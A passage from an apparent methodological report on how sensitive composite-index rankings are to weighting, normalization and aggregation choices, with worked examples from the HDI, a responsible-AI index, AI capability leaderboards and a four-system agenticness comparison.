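The first-order indices add up to about 0.5, so the choices acting separately explain only half of the variance. The weighting method explains little by itself, but its total effect, which includes interactions with the other choices, is more than eight times its first-order effect. Part of this interaction is built into the design, because the choice of expert has no effect under benefit-of-the-doubt weighting. The Netherlands did well when the geometric mean was combined with budget allocation and badly when the pairwise rule was combined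 with the analytic hierarchy process.

A builder with time to settle only one dispute should settle the choice with the highest first-order index. A choice with a total-effect index close to zero is safe to fix anywhere in its range.

On these figures, normalization can safely be held constant, but that result would not carry over to agenticness. The alternatives tested for the Technology Achievement Index did not include switching an indicator between a linear and a logarithmic scale, and the pairwise rule ignores normalization altogether. In the earlier example with systems P and Q, taking the logarithm of task length was enough to change the winner, so an agenticness index needs to include that switch among the alternatives it tests.

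The Handbook's method recalculates the index n × (k + 2) times for k choices, where n is between a few hundred and a few thousand. With six choices and an n of 1,000, the builder recalculates the index 8,000 times, which an ordinary computer can do quickly for a few dozen systems.

### Pairs that no weights can reverse

A builder can also test weights without simulation. If one system scores at least as high as another on every dimension, it dominates the other, and no set of weights can put it behind. If it scores lower on even one dimension, some weights will put it behind, such as placing all the weight on that dimension. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, call a comparison fully robust if one unit dominates the other.

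Dominance suits agenticness levels because it uses only their order, so the result doesn't depend on how far apart anyone thinks the levels are.

In the 2004 HDI, which still used the arithmetic mean, 69.7% of all pairs among 177 countries were fully robust. That share is high mainly because health, education and income rise together. If the three were unrelated, one country would score higher on all of them, as full robustness requires, in only 25% of pairs. The figure falls to 12.5% with four unrelated dimensions and 0.2% with ten, ignoring ties. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, link the share of robust pairs to Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With two components and no ties, the share of robust pairs is (1 + tau) / 2. A high share can therefore mean that the components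 are redundant, as well as that the ranking is solid.

For the remaining pairs, Foster and colleagues measure how far the weights can move before the order reverses. Let A be the higher-ranked unit's lead under the builder's weights, and let B be the lower-ranked unit's biggest lead on any single dimension. Then

r = A / (A + B)

To see why, suppose the builder keeps a share 1 − ε of the original weights and lets a critic distribute the remaining ε freely. The critic reduces the higher-ranked unit's lead the most by putting all of ε on the dimension where the lower-ranked unit leads by B. The gap between the two units is then (1 − ε)A − εB, which reaches zero when ε equals r. If r is 100%, no critic can reverse the pair's order. For an index that uses the geometric mean, the same method works on the logarithms of the scores.

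Three pairs from the 2004 HDI show how r differs from the gap in scores:

| Pair | Lead (A) | Largest opposite lead (B) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | None | 100% |
| Iceland over United States | 0.012 | 0.031, on income | 27.9% |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | 0.037, on health | 14.3% |

Australia leads Sweden by as much as Ireland leads Canada. No set of weights puts Sweden ahead of Australia, but Canada overtakes Ireland once health gets about 43% of the weight and the other two dimensions split the rest evenly. A reader who saw only the scores would trust both leads equally.

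Most of the robust pairs involve countries that are far apart in the ranking. Across all 177 countries, about 92% of pairs had an r of at least 25%, but among the top ten countries only 20 of the 45 pairs did, and only four were fully robust. Japan's lead over the United States had an r of 0.7%. An agenticness index would probably have the same problem. Its users would care most about the order of a few leading systems with similar scores, and the share of robust pairs across all systems would be a poor guide to how robust that order is.

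The choice of weights can also affect whether a country appears to have improved over time. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, recalculated the HDI for 123 countries between 1980 and 2013. They varied the weights on health and education between 10% and 70% each, and the weight on income between 5% and 80%. With the arithmetic mean, 111 countries improved between 1980 and 1985, but only 78 did so under every permitted set of weights. In many of the others, incomes had fallen while health or schooling improved. Between 2000 and 2013, all 123 countries improved, 115 of them under every permitted set. The geometric mean gave similar results.

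All of these figures come from varying only the weights. Seth and McGillivray also report an earlier analysis of the 2002 HDI by Cherchye and colleagues, who varied normalization and aggregation at the same time and found that nearly 75% of pairs were reversible. So although roughly 70% of HDI comparisons hold under any change of weights, anyone who claims that the HDI is robust should name the choices they varied.

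### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI is a useful current model, because Adeleke and colleagues publish an interval beside each country's rank. Their index scores 135 countries on three pillars. Government policy on AI has 60% of the weight, enabling conditions such as the rule of law have 30%, and the engagement of civil society organizations has 10%. They recalculated the ranking 48 times:

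| What varied | Rankings |
|---|---|
| Seven normalization methods, each with three sets of weights and two kinds of mean | 42 |
| Indicator ranks combined directly, without the pillars | 4 |
| Copeland's method, applied to the pillars | 1 |
| Data without the imputed values | 1 |

Five of the seven normalization methods are linear, including min–max, z-scores and goalposts. The other two are percentile ranks and a method that sets every indicator's median to 50. The three sets of weights are the published weights, equal weights, and weights drawn at random from a preset range.

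Normalization changed the ranking least. Weights mattered more, and equal weights moved countries further than the random ones, which were closer to the published weights by design. Geometric means and Copeland's method changed the ranking most, even though Adeleke and colleagues had softened the geometric mean. Because many countries score zero on some survey indicators, the researchers added 50 to each pillar score before taking the mean and subtracted 50 afterward. With two equally weighted pillars, scores of 80 and 0 then give 30.6, compared with 40 under the arithmetic mean and 0 under an ordinary geometric mean.

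For the published intervals, they used only the 15 rankings that combine a linear normalization method with the arithmetic mean, and dropped each country's highest and lowest rank. The interval covers the remaining 13. A chart lists the countries in order of published rank, with a bar for each interval and a dot for the median. These are some of the results:

| Country | Published rank | Interval |
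|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| Latvia | 9 | 8–23 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Mexico | 81 | 63–85 |
| Afghanistan | 134 | 133–134 |

About a third of the countries have an interval of five places or less, and about two thirds have one of ten places or less. As in the Technology Achievement Index, ranks vary less at the top and bottom of the table than in the middle. A published rank can also lie close to one end of its interval. China, for example, could easily have ranked 20 places lower under another of these methods, but hardly any higher. Publishing both ends of the interval is better than giving an error of "plus or minus 16", which would hide this asymmetry.

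The intervals leave out the geometric means and the rank-based methods, so they are narrower than intervals based on all 47 rankings on imputed data would be. Adeleke and colleagues explain that they used the linear rankings because these match their chosen method and are easier to interpret. The first reason is sound, since someone who accepts full compensation between pillars doesn't need to know what happens without it. But they also describe the geometric mean as the choice that most challenges the results. A reader who doubts that good policies should make up for an absent civil society would want the wider interval as well, and printing both would be easy.

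The 15 rankings also represent less variety than one might expect, because they come from only three sets of weights, each combined with five normalization methods that give similar results. Counting rankings doesn't produce a probability, so we can't say how likely it is that China's true rank lies in the interval of 40–72.

The test left some choices fixed. The index cuts a country's score by 4% to 10% if its government has deployed AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, which affects 35 countries, and none of the variations changes the size of this penalty. The intervals also don't reflect uncertainty in the researchers' coding of the survey evidence. In separate checks, replacing imputed values with zeros moved Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda by ten places or more. Leaving out a single indicator had little effect. Removing the most influential one, the share of low-carbon electricity,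 moved countries by a combined 34 places, or about a quarter of a place per country.

### A small index that passed its tests

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 31 jurisdictions (30 countries and the European Union) on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. It weights policy and professional readiness at 20% each, and institutions, research, public discourse and adaptive capacity at 15% each. Language models scored each jurisdiction out of 100 in each category, and reviewers then revised the scores. The United Kingdom came first with 49 and Turkey last with 14.25.

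Rost recalculated the ranking in several ways:

| Test | Rank correlation with the published ranking | Typical shift in places |
|---|---|---|
| The two largest weights moved by 5 percentage points | Above 0.99 | Less than 1.3 |
| Equal weights | 0.995 | 0.9 |
| 30% each for research and adaptive capacity, 10% for the rest | 0.957 | 2.6 |
| Geometric mean | 0.982 | 1.7 |

The last column converts the correlations into root-mean-square shifts. Under the geometric mean, Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 0.906, so about 22 of the 465 pairs changed order. Italy fell furthest, from 24th to 29th, because it scored 10 or less in three categories.

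The first two tests were not demanding. Equal weights mean 16.7% per category, so no weight moved by more than 3.3 percentage points. On the published category scores, that switch changes totals by between −0.35 points (Mexico) and +1.7 points (the Netherlands). Changes this small could hardly reorder scores that range from 14 to 49. Moving two weights by 5 percentage points is only slightly more demanding. The category scores are also correlated, with one principal component explaining 70.7% of their variance, so any change of weights matters less.

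The test with two weights at 30% moved ten of the 31 jurisdictions into a different readiness tier, such as from "partially prepared" to "minimally prepared", even though the rank correlation stayed at 0.957. If a law had depended on the tier, those ten would have faced different rules. A rank correlation close to 1 doesn't rule out changes like this, so a builder whose index has thresholds should count the units that cross them.

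Some of the ranking depends less on the weights than these tests could show. The United Kingdom scores at least as high as the European Union in all six categories, so no choice of weights can put the EU ahead. The UK's lead over the United States has an r of 31% on the published category scores, so the US would overtake it only if institutional engagement had a weight of about 41% instead of 15%.

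Errors in the scores leave far more pairs of jurisdictions in doubt than equal weights do. Rost found that a jurisdiction's total had an average standard deviation of 4.39 points across repeated scoring runs, and the Netherlands' total ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. If every published total carries an independent error of 4.39 points, two jurisdictions have to differ by about 12 points before the gap is distinguishable from noise at the 95% level, and only about 37% of pairs do. If averaging or review made the published totals as accurate as the mean of three runs, the share would rise to about 61%. Rost therefore advises readers to rely on the tiers and to treat ranks within a tier as indicative.

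An agenticness index scored by people or language models would face the same problem. Its uncertainty analysis should include a random choice of rater, as the Technology Achievement Index test included a random choice of expert. Otherwise the intervals will reflect disputes about the method but not mistakes in the data.

### What makes a weighting defensible

Any index looks stable if the test covers a narrow enough range of weights. The table below uses the r values that Foster and colleagues published for the top ten countries in the 2004 HDI. The first column is ε, the share of the weight that a critic may redistribute.

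| Share the critic controls | Range of each weight | Pairs that keep their order, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% to 37% | 38 |
| 10% | 30% to 40% | 33 |
| 25% | 25% to 50% | 20 |
| 50% | 17% to 67% | 13 |
| 100% | 0% to 100% | 4 |

A builder could describe the same ten countries as 84% robust or 9% robust by choosing the first row or the last. Both figures are correct, but neither means much unless the builder justifies the range it is based on.

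The widest range of weights is too wide for most purposes because it includes weightings with 100% on one dimension. Seth and McGillivray point out that such weightings contradict the reason for building a multidimensional index, so a reversal that needs them is a poor objection to the ranking. They also criticize Foster and colleagues' measure because a builder has no obvious way to decide how much confidence to place in the original weights. Their own method starts with agreed minimum and maximum weights for each dimension. It then compares two units only at the corners of the permitted region, because a unit that leads at every corner also leads everywhere in between.

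This makes the test easier to explain, but people still have to agree on the limits. Seth and McGillivray assume a consensus exists, and their limits for the HDI are an illustration rather than the result of a survey. No such consensus exists yet for agenticness. A reasonable substitute is to call a weighting defensible if someone who knows the subject can justify its trade-offs by the purpose of the index, without first seeing which systems it favors. The range should then cover the weights such people propose. The survey described earlier, of safety researchers, regulators and others, could establish those weights.

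The range of weights to test depends heavily on the index's purpose. In the earlier example, generality had a weight of 35% for predicting loss of control and 10% for assigning liability. If an index has a stated purpose, the test needs to cover only the disagreement about the weights for that purpose. If the builder publishes a general "agenticness score" for any use, both weightings are defensible, and a test that moved each weight by 5 points would miss most of the dispute.

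The builder should fix the range before calculating any ranks, because it is tempting afterward to justify excluding weights that change the result. Publishing r for every pair of neighboring systems would also help. A regulator who considers 25% a fair share for a critic could then see which systems keep their lead, even if the builder had tested only 10%.

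## How far AI leaderboards move when the weights change

AI leaderboards are also composite indices, and some of their builders have recalculated the rankings with different weights. Most of these leaderboards measure capability rather than agenticness, but they cover far more systems than anyone has rated for agenticness.

### A leaderboard with 23 possible leaders

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) tested the Open LLM Leaderboard v2 using data on 4,576 models. The leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, averages six benchmarks with equal weights: IFEval (following instructions), BBH and MuSR (reasoning), MATH, GPQA (science) and MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge).

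They first estimated how many independent signals the six scores contain:

effective dimensionality = (v₁ + … + v₆)² / (v₁² + … + v₆²)

Each v is the variance that one principal component captures. The result would be 6 if all six components captured the same amount and 1 if a single component captured everything. It was about 1.7, because the first component captured 76% of the variance. BBH and MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96, so the leaderboard counts almost the same ranking twice.

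Sha and Zhao then drew 10,000 random sets of six weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate positive numbers that sum to 1. A setting called α controls how unequal the weights tend to be. When α is 1, every possible set of weights is equally likely, and the largest weight averages 41%. A higher α tends to keep each weight closer to 16.7%, while an α near zero usually puts most of the weight on one or two benchmarks.

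| α | Standard deviation of each weight | Draws in which the leader changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 percentage points | 12% |
| 5 | 7 percentage points | 19% |
| 1 | 14 percentage points | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29 percentage points | 63% |

Twenty-three models, only 0.5% of the field, came first in at least one draw with α at 1. Readers can therefore use the leaderboard to identify a small group of strong models, but it is a poor guide to which of them is best. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

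The leader changes often even though one general axis explains most of the variance, because the top models all do well on that axis and their order depends on whatever else the benchmarks measure. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by total score and analyzed them 500 at a time. The effective dimensionality fell to 1.4 among fairly strong models and rose again to about 2.5 among the strongest, so the strongest models differ from one another in more ways than the fairly strong ones do.

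Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. When they dropped MMLU-Pro, the new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.946 with the original, but the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved more than 100 places. Across sets of four benchmarks, tau ranged from 0.943 down to 0.764, and at the lowest value about 12% of all pairs of models changed order.

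These figures don't fully support the conclusion, because dropping a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Keeping four of the six benchmarks at 25% each moves the weights slightly less far from equal than a typical random draw with α at 1. Sha and Zhao also describe the effect of dropping benchmarks mainly by Kendall's tau and the effect of random weights mainly by changes of leader, and the two measures are hard to compare. A better argument for their view is that random weights only redistribute importance among the six benchmarks, so they can't give any weight to a skill that all six leave out.

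They also prove that if two standardized benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, no average of the two with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ) / 2) with both. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, MATH and MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, so the limit was 0.42. Across the full leaderboard, the correlation was about 0.5, which raises the limit to 0.87. If two dimensions of agenticness were negatively correlated among the systems being compared, an index of the two would represent at least one of them poorly under any weights.

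The leaderboard covers older open models, many of them probably closely related. The wider dataset in *BenchScope* has more than 8,400 model evaluations but only about 700 model families. The 38% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a list of 20 or 30 current products from competing companies.

### Agent benchmarks whose order barely moved

Three benchmarks of AI agents gave much more stable results. Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, had seven models run a simulated online clothing store. The total gives 70% to business results (growth in the store's net assets), 20% to reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 10% to continuity (the share of working periods the agent attended). They recalculated it with 40% on reliability and again with business results alone:

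| Model | Business | Reliability | Published weights | 40% reliability | Business only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.614 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 | 0.573 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 | 0.465 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 | 0.440 |
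| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 | 0.398 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 | 0.226 |

Only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol changed places. No other pair could have, because in each of the other 20 pairs one model scores higher on both business and reliability. Every model scored a perfect 1.000 for continuity, so continuity doesn't affect the order at any weight below 100%. With continuity kept at 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Gemini once reliability gets about 31% of the weight.

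Human experts' lead over DeepSeek is less secure. They averaged 0.708 on the same tasks, compared with DeepSeek's 0.700. The experts were more reliable (0.944) but had slightly worse business results (0.599), so DeepSeek would lead if reliability had less than about 13% of the weight. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also count how often runs clear a pass mark, and DeepSeek leads on that measure by 49% to 39%.

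*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had four models complete online psychology experiments in a web browser. It gave 15% of the weight to finishing the experiment, 35% to accuracy and 50% to reproducing human response patterns. The models scored 58.6, 44.2, 36.1 and 26.4, and their order stayed the same under three other weightings, including one that put all the weight on response patterns. This is unsurprising, because neighboring models were 8 to 14 points apart and the most extreme weighting lowered every score by 4 to 6 points, so it narrowed no gap by more than about 2.

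The treatment of unfinished experiments mattered more. Only 41 of the 100 sessions with the last-placed model, from Alibaba's Qwen series, produced enough data to test most of the response patterns. When Fernandez and colleagues averaged only sessions that met this standard, the model's score rose from 26.4 to 48.3 and it moved up to third. Anyone building an agenticness index would face a similar choice with an agent that often gives up but works well when it continues.

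Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, tested 14 models on office workflows and on professional consultations in fields such as law and finance. Each run gets this score:

score = safety × (α × completion + (1 − α) × robustness)

Here α is simply the weight on completion, normally 0.8. Robustness is the share of the tools hit by deliberate errors that the agent later gets to work. Safety is a gate: a forbidden action, such as emailing someone the task never authorized, sets the whole score to zero. Ye and colleagues varied α on the 161 general tasks and compared each ranking with the original:

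| α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, average score | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau, tasks passed in all three attempts | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

A tau of 0.93 means that about three of the 91 pairs changed order. This was an easy test to pass because Ye and colleagues injected no errors in the main runs, and their formula then gives a robustness score of 1. Changing α therefore moved weight between completion and a nearly constant term.

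This also explains why the second row varies more. A run passes if it scores at least 0.75. If safety and robustness are both 1, it needs a completion score of 0.50 to pass when α is 0.5, 0.69 when α is 0.8, and 0.75 when α is 1. The variation in the second row therefore mostly reflects changes in the completion score needed to pass.

The mix of tasks also sets weights, because the overall average counts every task equally. The 161 general tasks get 81% of the weight and the 38 dialogue tasks get 19%. Giving each group half the weight would reverse the order of five pairs of models on the published average scores, more than any value of α did on the general tasks. MiMo V2 Omni would fall from 10th to 12th because it is much weaker at dialogue.

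### Why the results differ

| Benchmark | Systems | Weights tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 4,576 | 10,000 random sets | New leader in 12% to 63% of draws |
| StoreBench | 7 | Two alternatives | 1 of 21 pairs reversed |
| CogArena | 4 | Three alternatives | None of 6 pairs reversed |
| Claw-Eval, average score | 14 | Five alternatives | At most about 3 of 91 pairs reversed |

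The number of systems explains part of the difference. On a leaderboard of thousands, many models score just below the leader, and the right change in weights can put any of them first, while on a list of four only three models could replace the leader. The large leaderboard also looks more fragile because Sha and Zhao count changes at the top, while a rank correlation counts every pair of models equally, including pairs that nobody would expect to switch order.

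The range of weights also matters. Even with 10,000 random draws, StoreBench's leader would never have changed, because DeepSeek scores highest on both components that vary. CogArena's leader would probably have stayed first too. These two rankings are stable because of the models' scores, but Claw-Eval's result depends on one of the weighted components hardly varying.

An agenticness index would probably cover a few dozen systems, closer in size to the agent benchmarks than to the large leaderboard. However, its builder couldn't count on dominance, where one system beats another on every measure, to keep the ranking stable when the weights change. In StoreBench, good management improves both profits and delivery times, whereas a developer can give an agent broad skills and few permissions, or the reverse.

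### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Among current models, the clearest example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. Version 5, released on October 27, averages nine tests in four categories, each with 25% of the weight:

| Category | Test | Weight | Leading model at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: office tasks that produce files | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
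| | AutomationBench-AA: workflows across business apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| | GDP.pdf: questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to open-source software | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0: tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: research tasks in a terminal | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
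| | CritPt v2, hard subset: research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience: knowing facts and not inventing them | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | HLE-Diamond: expert-level questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Six models each led at least one test, so any of them could have ranked first if the firm had given that test enough weight.

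Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the number of questions in each test, which shows how small a one-point lead is. CritPt's hard subset has 40 questions and counts for 10% of the index, so a model that solves four more of them gains one point.

Normalization also affects the totals. Most of the tests produce percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which rises when a model beats others in direct comparisons. The index converts this rating using fixed goalposts of 500 and 2,500 (Raschka, 2026). An extra 100 Elo points therefore add 0.75 points to the index. If the upper goalpost were 2,000, they would add a full point, as much as Opus's lead over Astra.

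### How much science it takes to change the leader

GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Opus 5.5 on both science tests, so a high enough weight on science would put it first. The published scores are enough to estimate that weight. The score below for the other three categories combined is the value that produces each model's published total.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59 | 63 |
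| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61 | 72 |
| Science category (60% and 40%) | 59.8 | 66.6 |
| Average of the other three categories | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| Total with science at 25% | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| Total with science at 35% | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Total with science at 40% | 58.4 | 58.9 |

Astra leads Opus by 6.8 points on science and trails it by an average of 3.6 points on the other three categories. The two models tie when science has a weight of 3.6 / (3.6 + 6.8), or about 35%, and the other categories have about 22% each. Because Artificial Analysis rounds its totals, Opus's true overall lead could be between 0 and 2 points, so the science weight at which they tie could be between 25% and 42%.

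The calculation also assumes that Astra's CritPt score would be the same at maximum effort. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis reported Astra's total of 57 at maximum effort but its CritPt score of 72% at high effort, a lower setting. If Astra scored 61% on CritPt at maximum effort, the same as Opus, the weight on science would have to be about 47%.

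A smaller shift in weight would change the leader if it all went to CritPt. Under the same assumption about effort, Astra's 11-point lead on CritPt gives an r of about 8%, where r is the share of the weights a critic must control to reverse the ranking of a pair. This means raising CritPt's weight from 10% to 17.5% and shrinking the others in proportion. Whether either change is defensible depends on the index's purpose. A 35% weight on science is easy to justify for an index of research ability and harder to justify for an index of office work.

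The effort setting can matter far more than these weights. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort but 35 at low effort, which is below the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort (36). Maximum effort also costs about ten times as much per task for Opus. A table with only one score per model would hide this 23-point range.

The order at the top lasted only a day. On October 28, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place.

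### When the tests change

The apparent gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, also widened in version 5. Artificial Analysis reported that the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. The firm had added two tests, upgraded three and removed three others, but companies had also released new models.

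Two models scored in both versions help separate these causes. When version 4.3 came out, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points and ranked GLM-5.3 among the top two open-weight models, ahead of a model with 42, so Astra led GLM-5.3 by at most 11 points. In version 5, Astra scored 57 and GLM-5.3 scored 32, a gap of 25. If Artificial Analysis used the same settings both times, the revision alone widened the gap by at least 14 points.

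Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model, hid some of that effect. It was the highest-scoring model listed as open-weight in version 5, with 46 points, but its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models with released weights scored 32 points, which put them 26 behind the leader. Counting the promised release narrows the gap by 14 points, more than the reported change between versions.

The scores on individual tests show where Kimi's 12-point deficit comes from:

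| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (upgraded) | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 46 | 28 at most | 2.7 at least |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (upgraded) | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |

These four tests have half the weight and account for at least 11 of the 12 points, allowing for rounding. The two models are nearly even across the other five tests, partly because Kimi leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The announcement doesn't name the two models behind the earlier 3-point gap, so the effect of new tests can't be separated exactly from the effect of new models. But the new and upgraded tests clearly account for most of the wider gap.

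The 12-point figure could still be right, since harder tests may reveal differences that older tests have become too easy to detect. But the two figures aren't evidence that open-weight models lost 9 points of ground in a few weeks.

Revisions also change the scores. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the highest score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3. A rule covering every model that scored above 60 would have applied to the leader before the revision but to no model afterward. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which uses a statistical model to put systems released years apart on one scale. A regulator could use the Progress Index to track trends and the main index to compare current models.

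### Agentic work within the index

Artificial Analysis does not publish a general agentic index. Version 4.0 had "Agents" as one of its four equal categories, but version 5 spreads agentic tasks across several categories. Tests in which the model uses tools now make up 70% of the total. Artificial Analysis also has a Coding Agent Index, which compares agents on software engineering, and six indexes for particular professions.

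The professional indexes mostly reuse the same tests with different weights. Artificial Analysis bases those weights on how often each kind of task appears in the profession's work:

| Index | Agentic knowledge work | Agentic tool use | Agentic coding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and operations | 30% | 35% | – | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 30% | 10% | – | 40% |
| Healthcare and medical | 25% | 15% | – | 40% |
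| Legal | 25% | 5% | – | 30% |
| Economics | 30% | – | – | 30% |
| Engineering | 15% | – | 15% | 30% |

AutomationBench-AA, the agentic tool-use component, has 5% of the weight in the main index. An extra 10 points on that test add half a point to a model's main score but 3.5 points to its strategy and operations score. Gemini 4 Argon, which leads the test but scored only 50 overall, gains the most per point from the higher weight. The firm can publicly defend basing weights on frequency, but this method ignores how much harm a mistake can do. A lawyer may rarely file documents through an automated workflow, yet one wrong filing can lose a case.

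All of these indexes measure how well a model performs when a tester gives it tools and a task. Their scores could therefore serve as indicators of goal complexity, but not of autonomy or efficacy, which depend on the deployment.

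## Agenticness rankings recomputed under other weights

Researchers have rated only a handful of AI systems for agenticness, so one can work out the ranking for every possible set of weights instead of trying a few. The figures below are new calculations from published ratings.

### Four systems under every possible weighting

Weighting Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's published levels equally puts Waymo's car first, a quarter of a point ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, followed by ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo. The table gives the difference in levels for each pair, with the higher-ranked system first. The last column gives the share of all possible weightings that keep that system ahead, if every weighting is equally likely.

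| Pair | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Stays ahead in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo over Claude | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 3/4 (75%) |
| ChatGPT-3.5 over AlphaGo | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 11/12 (92%) |
| Waymo over ChatGPT-3.5 | +2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | 17/18 (94%) |
| Claude over ChatGPT-3.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | All |
| Claude over AlphaGo | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 | All |
| Waymo over AlphaGo | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 | All |

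The last three pairs are cases of dominance, so no weights can reverse them. The closest pair is the one at the top of the ranking, and its 75% takes four steps to derive:

1. Multiply each difference by its weight and add. Waymo's lead over Claude is (weight on autonomy) + (weight on efficacy) − (weight on generality). Waymo therefore ranks higher exactly when autonomy and efficacy together have more weight than generality.
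2. Goal complexity drops out, because both systems have a 4. Rescale the other three weights so that they sum to 1. If all sets of four weights were equally likely, all sets of these three are too.
3. Draw each set of three weights as a point in an equilateral triangle, where each corner puts all the weight on one dimension. Claude leads when generality has more than half. Those points form a smaller triangle at the generality corner, with sides half as long.
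4. A triangle with sides half as long has a quarter of the area. Claude leads in 25% of weightings and Waymo in 75%.

There is a shortcut for any pair in which the lower-ranked system leads on only one dimension. If it leads there by d levels and trails by d₁, d₂ and so on elsewhere, then

share of weightings that put it ahead = d/(d + d₁) × d/(d + d₂) × …

The formula works because drawing an independent exponential random number for each dimension and dividing by their sum makes all weightings equally likely. AlphaGo leads ChatGPT-3.5 by one level on autonomy and trails it by 1, 1 and 2 levels on the other three dimensions, so it ranks higher in 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12 of weightings. ChatGPT-3.5 leads Waymo's car by one level on generality and trails it by 2, 2 and 1 on the others, so it ranks higher in 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/18. Both reversals occur only when a single dimension has more than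 half of the total weight.

The full order of the four systems holds in 2/3 of the weightings. Claude overtakes Waymo in 1/4 of them, and AlphaGo overtakes ChatGPT-3.5 in 1/12. These two changes never occur together, because the first requires more weight on generality than on autonomy and the second requires the opposite. ChatGPT-3.5 can overtake Waymo only if Claude does too, so the 1/4 already includes those cases. The order is therefore unchanged in 1 − 1/4 − 1/12 = 2/3 of the weightings.

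凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the *Nature* version of the framework, concludes from the same four systems that AI systems cannot be ranked on a single axis of agenticness. It notes that AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but less generality, and that Waymo's car is less general than Claude but has more direct physical effects. The conclusion is right for Waymo and Claude but too broad, because half of the six pairs have a definite order. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is at least as agentic as ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, so it ranks at least as high however the dimensions are weighted.

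### How the 75% changes with the assumptions

Treating all weightings as equally likely is a choice that is generous to extreme views, since it gives a weighting with 90% on generality as much credit as one close to equal. The table shows Waymo's lead over Claude under other assumptions. Sha and Zhao used the same kind of Dirichlet draws on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A higher α keeps the weights closer to equal.

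| Assumption | Weightings in which Waymo leads Claude |
|---|---|
| All weightings equally likely | 75% |
| No weight below 10% | 86% |
| No weight below 20% | All, apart from one tie |
| Dirichlet draws with α = 5 | 91% |
| Dirichlet draws with α = 10 | 97% |
| Weighted geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean | 66% |
| Levels 0 to 5 renumbered 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 | 89% |
| Step from 2 to 3 on generality counts double | 56% |

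The tie occurs when generality has 40% of the weight and each other dimension has 20%, so a builder who starts from equal weights would have to raise generality from 25% to 40% before Claude caught up. The entire order of the four systems also stays the same if every dimension has at least 20%.

The last two rows change the distances between levels, which the ratings don't specify, and move the result in opposite directions. Neither change can affect the three pairs in which one system dominates the other.

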